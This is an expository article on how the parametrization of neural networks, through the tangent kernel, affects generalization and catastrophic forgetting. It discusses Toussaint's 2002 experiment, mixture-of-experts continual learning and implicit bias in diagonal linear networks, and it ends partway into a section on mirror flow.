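# How the parametrization of a neural network, as distinct from its model class, shapes learning and forgetting

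## The functions a network can represent and the parameters that reach them

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The formula takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a score for "cat". Training changes the parameters until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Choosing a network fixes both its *model class*, the set of functions the formula can compute under some setting of its parameters, and its *parametrization*, the map from settings to functions. Both terms follow *On model selection and the disability of neural networks to decompose tasks* (Toussaint, 2002), which studied how the parametrization affects forgetting.

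If f_w is the function that parameters w produce, the parametrization is the map from w to f_w, and the model class is the set of all f_w. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) defines the model class as the image of the parametrization map and notes that this map is usually not one-to-one. For example, the formulas f(x) = w·x and f(x) = p·q·x have different parametrizations but the same model class, since both give every straight line through the origin. In the second formula, the pairs (p, q) = (2, 3) and (p, q) = (6, 1) both produce the line 6x.

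Much of learning theory concerns the model class, including how rich it is and how many examples a learner needs to pick out a good function from it. But training changes the function only by changing the parameters. So the parametrization determines which other answers change when training corrects one, including answers to unseen inputs and correct answers learned earlier.

### One step of training

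A network with one output maps each input a to a number f(a). If the target is t(a), the error is e(a) = t(a) − f(a), and the *squared error* loss on a is ½e(a)². *Gradient descent* computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, then subtracts η times that slope from the parameter, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

The *Jacobian*, J, is a table with a row for every input and a column for every parameter. Its entry J(a,i) is the rate at which the network's output on input a changes as parameter i changes. A training step on input a alone works as follows.

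1. The slope of the loss with respect to parameter i is −e(a)·J(a,i). With squared error, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is simply the prediction error, and the chain rule supplies the Jacobian entry.
2. Parameter i therefore moves by η·e(a)·J(a,i).
3. The output on some other input b responds to every parameter that moved. To first order, it changes by the sum over i of J(b,i) times the movement of parameter i.
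4. Substituting the movement from step 2 gives

Δf(b) ≈ η · K(a,b) · e(a), where K(a,b) is the sum over i of J(a,i)·J(b,i).

The neural tangent kernel, or *tangent kernel*, is the matrix K = JJᵀ, the Jacobian times its transpose. Toussaint called it the "functional metric". A diagonal entry K(a,a) is a sum of squares and determines how fast the network learns a. An off-diagonal entry K(a,b), which may be positive, negative or zero, determines how far b moves when the network trains on a. This movement is called *coadaptation*.

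The formula is approximate but accurate for small steps. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) tested it on a small network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. At small learning rates, applying the formula with the current Jacobian at each step and summing the results gave outputs negligibly different from the real network's. Using the starting Jacobian for the whole run gave errors orders of magnitude larger. K generally changes during training, so a kernel computed at the start may be a poor guide to the network's behavior at the end.

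*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates K in a real network by training a digit classifier for one deliberately large step on an image of a "4". The step also raised the probability of the answer "4" on an image of a "9", but had almost no effect on an image of a "0". Ren interprets K as a model-specific measure of similarity that often agrees with how similar images look to people. Over most of training, the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable, even while the size of K changed a lot. For classifiers that output probabilities, the formula includes an extra factor because the probabilities must sum to one, but it still contains K.

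### The same functions in new coordinates

We can describe the same model class with new parameters v, which determine the old ones through a smooth map w = g(v). If g reaches every w, the class still contains the same functions. But by the chain rule, the Jacobian changes from J to J·G, where G is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, so the kernel changes from J·Jᵀ to J·G·Gᵀ·Jᵀ.

Rotating the coordinates leaves K unchanged, and stretching them all by a factor c multiplies K by c², which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c². Most other changes of coordinates alter the proportions among K's entries, and no learning rate can undo that. The blog post *A Primer on Implicit Regularization* works through a case in which each weight w is the square of a new parameter u. The slope of u² is 2u, so the factor that enters the kernel is 4u², or 4w, and weights near zero hardly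 move while large ones move quickly. Because a square is never negative, the new coordinates also cannot represent functions that need negative weights, so the post keeps to positive weights for such cases.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the whole effect. It has two inputs, and its outputs on them, f1 and f2, can be any pair of numbers. *Table coordinates* give each output its own parameter, so f1 = u1 and f2 = u2. *Shared coordinates* use a common level s and a difference d, so f1 = s and f2 = s + d. Both systems can produce any pair of outputs, since we can always set s = f1 and d = f2 − f1 in the shared coordinates.

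Suppose both models start at (0, 0) and train only on input 1, with target 1 and learning rate 0.1. In table coordinates, u1 goes to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and on towards 1. u2 gets no gradient and stays at 0, so the model ends at (1, 0). In shared coordinates, the loss on input 1 depends only on s, which goes through the same values as u1. The difference d gets no gradient and stays at 0, but f2 is s + d, so f2 rises with f1 and the model ends at (1, 1). The loss on input 1 is the same in both runs at every step.

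| | Table coordinates | Shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the model can produce | all | all |
| K(1,1), K(1,2), K(2,2) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Result of training f1 from 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Result of training f2 from 0 to 1 instead | (0, 1) | (½, 1) |

In the shared coordinates of the bottom row, training f1 changes f2 by the same amount, but training f2 changes f1 by only half as much, even though K is symmetric. This is because training on input 2 changes s and d equally, so each supplies half of the rise in f2. Over a full run, the relative change in the untrained output is the ratio of K's off-diagonal entry to the diagonal entry of the trained input. This ratio is 1/1 when training f1 and 1/2 when training f2, and it does not depend on the overall stretch c.

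The changes in K described above depend on both the parametrization and the optimizer. Plain gradient descent uses ordinary distance between parameter settings in whatever coordinates it is given, so K can change when the coordinates do. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) describes the tangent kernel as invariant under reparametrization, which holds if the measure of distance changes along with the coordinates. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) proves that the natural gradient, an optimizer that corrects for the coordinates, is reparametrization invariant.

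### Generalization and forgetting from one entry

Whether the shared coordinates helped or hurt depends on the right answer for input 2, which was not in the training data. If inputs 1 and 2 are photographs of the same cat, the right answer is 1 for both, and the model has learned the second photograph without training on it. But if the right answer for input 2 is 0, the model was right at the start and training has made it wrong. The same entry, K(1,2) = 1, produces both the useful generalization and the *forgetting*, which is unwanted coadaptation on earlier material.

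*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) states this as two conditions on the kernel. K(a,a) must be nonzero so that an error on a can be corrected, and K(a,b) must be zero for every other b so that nothing is forgotten. A lookup table meets both conditions, but Lan and colleagues note that it gives up generalization. As a compromise, they ask only that K(a,b) be close to zero when a and b are dissimilar "in a certain sense". Most of the difficulty lies in specifying that sense, since the right notion of similarity depends on the task.

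*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses the dot product of two examples' loss gradients to distinguish transfer from interference. If it is positive, learning one example helps the other (transfer); if it is negative, learning one hurts the other (interference). For squared error, the dot product is e(a)·e(b)·K(a,b), so the kernel gives the strength of the coupling, and the sign depends on both errors as well as the kernel. When the model already has b exactly right, e(b) is zero and so is the dot product, which indicates neither transfer nor interference, even though the next step on a will push f(b) off its target. The damage is second order in the step size at first, and becomes first-order interference once the model has an error on b.

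The shared coordinates can still represent the answer (1, 0), at s = 1 and d = −1. Suppose training has left the model at (1, 1) and now returns to input 2, with target 0. This update moves the model to (½, 0), and training on input 1 again moves it to (1, ½). The next round takes it to (¾, 0) and then (1, ¼). Each round halves the error, so the model approaches (1, 0). The forgetting here results from the path training takes and the order of the data, not from the capacity of the model class.

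### Tasks in sequence, and how to measure what they cost

In practice, a network trains on whole tasks in sequence, first on task A, then on task B with no more examples from A, and perhaps then on C. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the usual definition of *catastrophic forgetting* as the loss of performance on earlier tasks that training on a new one often causes. The paper adds that researchers have linked this loss to the alignment of the tasks' gradients and the overlap of their tangent kernels.

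The one-step formula scales up. Let K(A,B) be the block of the kernel with the inputs of A as rows and those of B as columns. For a network whose Jacobian stays fixed, *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) gives the total change on A after training on B as

Δf(A) = −K(A,B) · (K(B,B) + λI)⁻¹ · r(B),

where r(B) is output minus target on B beforehand and λ is a regularization constant. With λ = 0 and a single input in each task, this is the ratio from the two-number example, and it returns the same 1 and ½. In the paper's measurements the damage was concentrated: between one and six directions in the space of task A's outputs carried 50 to 90 per cent of it.

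The size of that damage depends on how it is measured. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 90 per cent just after the network learns it, 94 after task 2 and 88 after task 3. The standard formula, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) states it, subtracts the final accuracy from the best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint and averages over the earlier tasks. Task 1 contributes 6 points. *Backward transfer* starts from the accuracy right after learning, so it records a drop of only 2 points. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) shows that the drop from the peak is never smaller than the drop from the accuracy right after learning. For language models, the natural scale is the loss itself. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) measures the rise in log perplexity (the average loss per token) since the model finished a task,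 and counts any improvement as zero. A method that damages one old task and improves another therefore looks worse under this measure than under one that lets gains offset losses.

These formulas don't share an agreed definition of forgetting. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that performance scores mix forgetting with backward transfer, and that a learner can lose information without its score changing immediately. A score can also fall while the information remains, which bears directly on the kernel. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then trained it on new people whose facts overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though none of that set's facts reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

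Their explanation relies on a shared component that acts much like the parameter s. In a simplified memory model, a training step on a new fact shifts the internal state of each old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. If all keys share a component, the old states shift together. The model then gives wrong answers, but the differences between the old facts survive, and undoing the common shift restores most of those facts. Similarly, if we added a third input f3 = s + d3 in the shared coordinates, training on input 1 would shift f2 and f3 by the same amount and preserve the gap between them. A single accuracy measurement therefore cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that is still stored but inaccessible, and tracking accuracy over training does this better.

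### What a clean test requires

We can attribute a difference in learning or forgetting to the parametrization only if the experiment holds everything else fixed: the functions the model can represent, the function it starts from, the data and their order, and the optimizer and its settings. The two-number example meets these conditions, but each is harder to meet with real networks.

Two networks with the same parametrization and the same starting function can learn at different speeds. In the formula f(x) = p·q·x, the settings p = q = 1 and p = 10, q = 0.1 give the same line. At x = 1 the kernel is p² + q², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second, so learning is about fifty times faster from the second. *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026) proves a related result for new features added to a network with their output coefficients at zero. Adding them leaves the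 network's function unchanged, but the next gradient step on those coefficients can change it differently depending on the features. If an experiment matches only the starting functions, the choice of starting parameters can therefore produce differences that look like effects of the parametrization.

The learning rate raises a similar problem. Because of the factor c², two parametrizations trained with the same nominal η may learn at quite different effective speeds, and the faster one may forget more for that reason alone. Comparing retention at equal progress on the new task, or tuning η separately for each parametrization, removes most of this problem.

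Linear networks, which stack linear layers with no nonlinearity between them, come close to isolating the effect of parametrization from that of model class. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) observes that fully connected and convolutional versions both represent exactly the linear predictors, yet gradient descent takes them to very different solutions. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots the diverging paths of several such networks started from identical coefficients.

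Many better-known comparisons don't hold the model class fixed, usually because they were designed for another purpose. Lan and colleagues reduced forgetting by replacing the usual activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit) with a bell-shaped one. This changed the kernel, as intended, but it also changed which functions the network can represent. A one-hidden-layer network of bell-shaped units has bounded output, while the output of one built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, can grow without limit. Lan and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, which found that a network's width strongly affects forgetting, but a wider network ordinarily represents more functions than a narrow one. Neither effect on forgetting can therefore be attributed to the parametrization alone.

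How much this matters depends on the inputs under study. If two networks can each produce any combination of outputs on a small set of inputs, they share a model class on that set, and a difference in forgetting there is fair evidence about parametrization, other things being equal. The classes still differ on other inputs, so a difference in extrapolation is much weaker evidence. Toussaint's own experiment, which compares a standard network with one whose hidden units compete, changes the model class in this way.

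## Two patterns learned in turn: the 2002 experiment

Toussaint framed the 2002 paper as a criticism of *model selection*, the search for a kind of model that predicts well on new data. Researchers usually arranged the candidates in a nested sequence from simple to complex and added a penalty for complexity to the training error. They might measure complexity by the number of parameters or the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. Neither measure depends on how the parameters map to functions, so the table and shared coordinates of the two-number example would receive the same penalty.

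### When learning splits into independent parts

Toussaint treats a function on a finite set of inputs as a lookup table with one entry per input. A gradient step on input a changes entry b by about 2α · K(a,b) · e(a), which is the earlier one-step formula with η = 2α, because Toussaint's squared error has no factor of ½. (The paper's derivation prints 2α twice in an intermediate expression, but the final formula is right.)

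Now suppose training draws input a with probability p(a). Two entries b and c may tend to change together, and their covariance measures how strongly:

C(b,c) = 4α² · Σ_a p(a) · K(a,b) · K(a,c) · e(a)² − (mean change in b) · (mean change in c).

Toussaint assumes that the last term is zero. The entries then split into two groups that learn independently exactly when K is a *block matrix* with those groups as its blocks, meaning that K(b,c) = 0 whenever b is in one group and c in the other.

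If K has this form, any training input a belongs to one block and cannot change entries in the other, so every product K(a,b)·K(a,c) contains a zero. Conversely, if learning is independent, the product must be zero for every a. Setting a = b gives K(b,b)·K(b,c) = 0. Since K(b,b) is positive whenever a gradient step can change b, K(b,c) must be zero.

K depends on the current parameters, so a block matrix at one moment guarantees independence only for the next small step. K stays a block matrix throughout training in the table coordinates, but in a real network the blocks may appear or disappear as the weights change.

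### Sigmoid units against competing units

The experiment has two inputs, the binary patterns 110 and 010, with targets +1 and −1. Training alternates between the two patterns every 100 steps.

The standard network has three inputs, four hidden units and one linear output. Hidden unit i computes x_i, the sum of its weighted inputs and a bias, and outputs the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−10x_i)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The second network uses a *softmax* in place of the sigmoid, so unit i outputs exp(30x_i) divided by the sum of exp(30x_j) over all four hidden units. The four outputs therefore sum to 1, and the factor 30 gives nearly all of that total to the unit with the largest x.

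Everything else is the same. Each network has 20 parameters, initially drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The learning rate α is 0.002 and the momentum is 0.5, so each step also adds half of the previous step.

In the standard network, the error on one pattern rose while the network trained on the other. Toussaint computed the expected slope of that error from K, and it agreed well with the measured slope. The cross-component K(110, 010) stayed clearly above zero. In the softmax network, the error on the untrained pattern hardly rose. The cross-component was small and fell sharply at step 200, when each pattern had had one turn of training.

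These curves could have depended on the particular initialization, so Toussaint also computed the cross-component at one million random initializations of each network. For the standard network, the values formed a bell shape centred near 1.5, with almost none close to zero. For the softmax network, they had two sharp peaks, at 0 and 1, and more than 10 per cent were below 0.1.

Both shapes follow from the formulas of the two networks. If h_i(a) is the output of hidden unit i on pattern a, the output weights contribute the sum over i of h_i(a)·h_i(b) to K(a,b), and the first-layer weights and biases contribute the rest. Sigmoid outputs are always positive, so the terms of this sum cannot cancel. At the starting scale used here, the sum averages about 1.2 and the first layer adds about 0.3, for a total of about 1.5. The diagonal entries average roughly 1.7 for 110 and 1.6 for 010, so an early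 step on one pattern moves the other about nine-tenths as far.

With strong competition, the sum is close to 1 if the same hidden unit wins on both patterns and close to 0 if different units win. Competition therefore makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. For the starts in the peak at 1, training still has to separate the patterns.

### Are standard networks "predisposed to forgetting"?

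Toussaint concluded that ordinary feed-forward networks, in which signals run only from input to output, are "predisposed to forgetting" whatever their topology. The two-pattern result supports a narrower claim, that the parametrization is a fair explanation for the difference in forgetting on these two inputs, since both networks can produce any pair of outputs for them. The model classes do differ over the whole input space. If only one softmax unit can be active at a time, four of them divide a three-dimensional space into at most four regions, each with a constant output, while four sharp sigmoid units, which switch independently, can create up to fifteen.

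The networks also learn at different speeds. When one softmax unit wins clearly, the diagonal of K is close to 1, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 for the sigmoid network, so the same α moves the sigmoid network further at the start. This difference affects how fast forgetting happens, but it does not explain why the ratio of cross-component to diagonal is near zero when different softmax units win.

The larger problem is generalizing from one tiny task to all feed-forward networks. Toussaint varied neither the topology nor the starting scale. The two patterns share two of their three digits but have opposite targets, so their similarity makes the cross-component harmful. If both targets had been +1, the same cross-component would have helped.

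There is also evidence against the general "disability" to decompose tasks that the paper's title describes. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) analyzed recurrent networks (which feed their activity back into themselves) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, most single units contributed similarly to both tasks being compared, but combinations of units separated the tasks clearly. Ordinary units can therefore support separate functions, though the study doesn't show that those functions would survive training on one task at a time.

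Toussaint proposed adding a penalty to model selection equal to the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of K, but left all experiments with it to future work. As written, the penalty can be reduced by shrinking the whole of K, which only slows learning, and a lookup table brings it to zero but cannot generalize.

### Crosstalk, experts and genes

In 1990 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto had already proposed dividing a network into separate *experts* as a remedy for *crosstalk*, an unwanted dependence between the states of two neurons (spatial) or between one neuron's states at different times (temporal). In Toussaint's terms, spatial crosstalk is coadaptation between two outputs for the same input, and temporal crosstalk is coadaptation between different inputs. If each input uses only one expert and the experts share no parameters, K is a block matrix.

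In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan describe a system that learns how to divide the task among its expert networks. A gating network assigns each expert a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the system's output is the weighted average of the experts' outputs.

1. Each expert gets a share of responsibility for the example, proportional to its gating weight times a factor that falls off rapidly with its error.
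2. Each expert corrects its own error in proportion to its share.
3. The gating weights move towards the shares.

An expert that starts slightly ahead on a pattern therefore receives most of the correction, and later most of the similar patterns. In one test, the system had to identify either which of nine objects appeared on a simulated retina or which of nine locations it appeared in. The gating network's only input was which question was being asked. In every simulation, an expert with hidden units learned the objects, and the expert without hidden units learned the locations, a task simple enough to learn without them. In another test, the modular system learned to move a robot arm with various payloads faster than a single network did. These tests cover learning speed and the division of labour, but not what the system retains when it learns tasks in sequence.

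The same limitation applies to Toussaint's companion experiment in *A neural model for multi-expert architectures*, which built competition and gating into individual neurons. One bit of an 8-bit input determined whether the network should copy the input or invert it. Averaged over 20 runs, four ways of training the gated network all beat a conventional network with ordinary links in place of the gates. With large initial weights, however, one gating neuron sometimes won every competition from the start, and the other half of the network never learned.

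Toussaint was mainly interested in evolving networks, and compared the parametrization to the *genotype-phenotype map*, which takes an organism's genes to its traits. Parameters correspond to genes, and the network's answers correspond to traits. A mutation changes the genes at random, and the map determines which traits change together, just as K determines which answers change together in a gradient step. Evolutionary algorithms can therefore obtain useful correlations by modelling them explicitly in their mutations or by using a good encoding. Toussaint argued that an evolutionary search over topologies of standard networks would rarely find one with a low cross-component, and that the search should include competing units.

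*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested evolved networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing among mutated networks. The study fine-tuned evolved and gradient-trained networks repeatedly through a cycle of image variations, such as moving a skull's mouth. The evolved network forgot least on four tasks that matched how it had divided up its image, but it had no advantage on a control task that cut across this division. A match between the network's coordinates and the new task therefore protected the old images, and separation alone would not provide that match.

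### Do experts reduce forgetting in current models?

Many large language models now use a *mixture of experts*. These models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a learned router sends each token to a few of many expert subnetworks, while a *dense* transformer uses one subnetwork for all tokens. Two tokens that go to different experts share no expert parameters, so those parameters add nothing to the corresponding entry of K. The rest of the network is shared and still contributes to that entry.

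*Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a dense model with four expert models that use about the same computation per token. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of code or German, with some English mixed in as *replay*. The expert models' loss on English rose less than the dense model's, and they also reached a lower loss on the new material. But they had about 2 billion parameters, while the dense model had roughly 570 million, and Thérien and colleagues attribute the better retention to that difference. Replay reduced forgetting far more than the choice of architecture did. One expert model's loss on English rose by 1.055 after training on German without replay, compared with 0.037 with it.

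In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on eight tasks in turn. They compared one shared adapter (a small trainable addition to the model) with routed experts. They also tried a finer scheme that splits each token's internal representation into slices and routes each slice separately.

| Comparison | No experts | Ordinary experts | Slice-wise routing |
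|---|---|---|---|
| Thérien and colleagues: rise in English loss after code, 30% replay | 0.059 | 0.044 to 0.050 | – |
| Same, after German, 40% replay | 0.066 | 0.037 to 0.042 | – |
| Chen and colleagues: backward transfer in points, 0.6-billion-parameter model | −19.0 | −11.2 | −4.5 |
| Same, 8-billion-parameter model | −7.3 | −5.5 | −5.1 |

The finer scheme also offers many more routes, so Chen and colleagues ran a control that gave both methods about 65,000 routes and the same number of parameters. Ordinary routing then scored −9.3, still about twice the loss of slice-wise routing. This is better evidence for separation itself than the dense comparisons, but it comes from the smaller model, and the gap nearly disappears on the larger one. A method without experts that keeps successive adapters in perpendicular directions scored −8.1 on the small model, better than both versions of ordinary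 routing.

Stronger competition or sparser updates do not reliably help. *Little by Little* (2025) sharpened the choice among whole-adapter experts over eight settings and found no improvement. *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) compared sparse with dense updates in a neural network and found no substantial difference in retention. The kernel may explain why. Lan and colleagues argue that if only the output weights train, two inputs that activate different features cannot interfere, but once the features also train, sparse activity no longer guarantees that they won't. Overlap alone doesn't determine what is forgotten either. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), strongly represented features survived comparatively well, and the losses were mainly in features that were both weakly represented and heavily overlapping.

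The router can also cause forgetting, a problem Toussaint anticipated in noting that an adaptive gate spoils the clean block matrix. If training on a new task changes the router, it may send old inputs to the wrong experts even when those experts are intact. *MoB* (2025) calls this "gater forgetting". Li, Lin and colleagues proved in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) that, for a series of linear regression tasks, the system settles only if the router stops updating after enough rounds. In their model, adding experts also lengthens the exploration phase and need not improve the result. In image segmentation experiments, *ROTE* (2026) found that updating the router and experts at the same pace made forgetting worse.

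In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model of similar pretraining loss. They froze the routers and trained both models on books, mathematics, code and German, each in a separate run. The two improved about equally on the new material, but the dense model forgot 21 per cent more. The models also differ in size and in which functions they can represent, so the difference in forgetting cannot be attributed to the parametrization alone.

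Their theoretical analysis better isolates the effect of parametrization. In a simplified expert layer, every input first passes through a shared matrix V and then through its own expert's matrices. Training on one kind of input changes V, and this change alone worsens the answers on other kinds. The damage grows with the square of training time at first, and is larger when the old and new inputs rely on overlapping directions. Chu and colleagues point out that V is redundant, since the experts' own matrices can absorb any change V might make. Freezing V would therefore remove this source of forgetting without changing which functions the layer can represent.

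## Lines and sparse vectors: how coordinates decide which fitting function is found

The parametrization affects both forgetting and the network's answers on unseen inputs. Its effect on those answers is greatest when many functions fit the training data equally well. The simplest example is fitting a straight line to one point.

### One point, three ways to write a line

Suppose a model can produce any straight line, and the only training example is the input x = 1 with target 1. Infinitely many lines fit. We can write the line in three ways:

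1. f(x) = a + bx.
2. f(x) = a + 10bx, which is what the first formula becomes if we measure x in millimetres instead of centimetres.
3. f(x) = a + b(x − 1), which measures x from the training point. Centring the inputs on their average, a routine step in preparing data, has this effect here.

Each formula can represent every line. Each starts at a = b = 0, which gives the flat line f(x) = 0, and trains on the same example by gradient descent on squared error, so they differ only in their coordinates.

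The output is linear in a and b in all three formulas, so K stays fixed during training. The untrained output f(10) therefore moves K(10,1)/K(1,1) times as far as the trained output f(1), as in the two-number example. Since f(1) goes from 0 to 1, f(10) ends at exactly this ratio.

- In the first formula, the output changes at rate 1 with a and at rate x with b. So K(10,1) = 1 + 10·1 = 11 and K(1,1) = 2, and the prediction is 11/2 = 5.5.
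- In the second, the rates are 1 and 10x. So K(10,1) = 1 + 100·10 = 1001 and K(1,1) = 101, and the prediction is 1001/101, or about 9.91.
- In the third, the rates are 1 and x − 1, and the second rate is zero at the training point. So K(10,1) = K(1,1) = 1, and the prediction is 1.

| Coordinates | Final a and b | Line learned | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + bx | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 + 0.5x | 5.5 |
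| a + 10bx | 1/101, 10/101 | about 0.01 + 0.99x | about 9.91 |
| a + b(x − 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final parameters follow from a general rule. If gradient descent on a linear model converges to a perfect fit, it ends at the fitting parameters nearest to where it started. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) gives a short proof. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so the total displacement is too, and any such displacement is perpendicular to the set of solutions. In the (a, b) plane, the requirement f(1) = 1 gives a different line for each of the three formulas (a + b = 1, a + 10b = 1 and a = 1), and each line has a different point nearest the origin.

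The learning rate cannot explain the difference. Training converges at any rate below 1 with the first formula and below about 0.02 with the second, but within those ranges the rate affects only how fast training reaches the line in the table.

Other coordinates give predictions besides these three. For example, a + 10b(x − 0.9) gives K(1,1) = 2 and K(10,1) = 92, so the model predicts 46. We can obtain any slope by choosing where to centre x and how much to stretch it. If we added a second training point at a different x, only one line would fit, and training would reach it with every formula, though by different paths.

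### Squares in place of weights

A linear change of coordinates sets K once for the whole run. A nonlinear change makes K depend on the weights, so training can come to favour some directions as it proceeds. The standard example is the *diagonal linear network*, which Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed in detail. A linear model predicts b1·x1 + b2·x2 and so on. The diagonal network writes each coefficient as

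b_i = u_i² − v_i²

and trains u_i and v_i. Every positive or negative coefficient remains available, so the model class is still the set of all linear functions. The name comes from a closely related form with two linear layers, in which each input has its own hidden unit and the weight matrices are therefore diagonal. Subtracting v_i² also lets training start from the zero function. If u_i = v_i = α, all coefficients are zero but the gradients are not, whereas u_i² alone would be stuck at u_i = 0.

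Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 2. A perfect fit requires b1 + 2b2 = 2, and the prediction on the new input (1, 0) is b1. Among the solutions, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest Euclidean norm, √(b1² + b2²). The solution (0, 1) has the smallest *L1 norm*, |b1| + |b2|, because a unit of b2 adds twice as much to the output on the training example as a unit of b1. It is also *sparse*, meaning few of its coefficients are nonzero.

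Gradient flow can reach either one, depending on α. Let e be the error, target minus output, and let E be the error accumulated over training time.

1. With loss ½e², u_i changes at the rate 2·u_i·x_i·e, and v_i at the rate −2·v_i·x_i·e.
2. So u_i = α·exp(2x_iE) and v_i = α·exp(−2x_iE).
3. Squaring and subtracting gives b_i = 2α²·sinh(4x_iE), where sinh(z) = ½(eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ), with e here the usual base of exponentials.
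4. Writing θ = 4E, we have b1 = 2α²·sinh θ and b2 = 2α²·sinh 2θ. Their ratio b2/b1 is 2·cosh θ, where cosh(z) = ½(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

At θ = 0 the ratio is 2. If α is large, a tiny θ is enough to fit the example, so the ratio stays near 2 and the model ends near (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, θ has to grow large to fit it. As α shrinks, the ratio grows without bound and the solution approaches (0, 1). Solving the equations for particular values of α gives the following.

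| Starting size α | Solution (b1, b2) | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | (0.342, 0.829) | 0.342 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |
| approaching 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

The tangent kernel K explains the pattern. For inputs x and x′, it is the sum over i of 4(u_i² + v_i²)·x_i·x′_i. With a large α, the factors u_i² + v_i² hardly change in relative terms, so K stays nearly fixed and the model behaves like one with plain coefficients. This is *lazy* training, which Woodworth and colleagues call the kernel regime. In *rich* training, which occurs with a small α, a coefficient that becomes larger in magnitude than the others also has a larger factor, so it grows faster and the gap widens.

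Every row of the table starts from the zero function and uses the same parametrization, so the differences between rows come from the starting parameters. The parametrization makes those differences possible, because plain coefficients that start at zero end at the non-sparse solution (0.4, 0.8) whatever the scale.

As with the shared coordinates, which solution is better depends on the right answer for the new input. If that answer is 0 and the input is the next task, the sparse model doesn't need to change. The other model has to lower b1 from 0.4 to 0, which reduces its answer on the first task from 2 to 1.6. Other coordinates can favour more even weights. *A Primer on Implicit Regularization* plots the case in which each positive weight is a fractional power of its parameter. Large weights then take small steps, and training from a small start favours weights of similar size.

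When the true function is sparse, choosing the minimum-L1 solution can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Woodworth and colleagues consider random inputs with d features, only r of which affect the output. Up to constant factors, the minimum-L1 solution generalizes well from r·log d examples, while the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution needs d.

### How small is small?

Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderate α is enough to come close to the smallest Euclidean norm, but their guarantee for the L1 norm requires an exponentially small α. They also prove that α must be that small for the potential function behind this bias to approximate the L1 norm for all coefficient vectors at once.

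The example above is an easy case, because b1 ends close to α. If we change the training input to (1, 1.1) and the target to 1.1, the minimum-L1 solution is still (0, 1), but the first feature is now nearly as useful as the second. By the same equations, b1 falls to 0.01 only when α is about 10⁻¹¹. Training from such a small α is also slow, because the gradients vanish at u = v = 0.

With b_i = u_i³ − v_i³, or any higher power, the two limits don't change, but α no longer has to be exponentially small. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of infinitesimal initialization to deep diagonal networks and a broader class of two-layer ones, and finds that the limit minimizes a modified L1 norm.

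The balance between layers matters as well as the scale. In the two-layer form, each coefficient comes from products of an input weight and an output weight. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the sum of the squares of these two weights at initialization controls the transition between lazy and rich training, so a network can train lazily even when their product is tiny, if one of them is large.

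### Mirror flow and the hyperbolic entropy

The calculation for one example generalizes through *mirror flow*. Ordinary gradient flow moves the coefficients b directly down the slope of the loss L. Mirror flow instead fixes a strictly convex function R, called the potential, and moves the slope of R:

d/dt ∇R(b) = −∇L(b).

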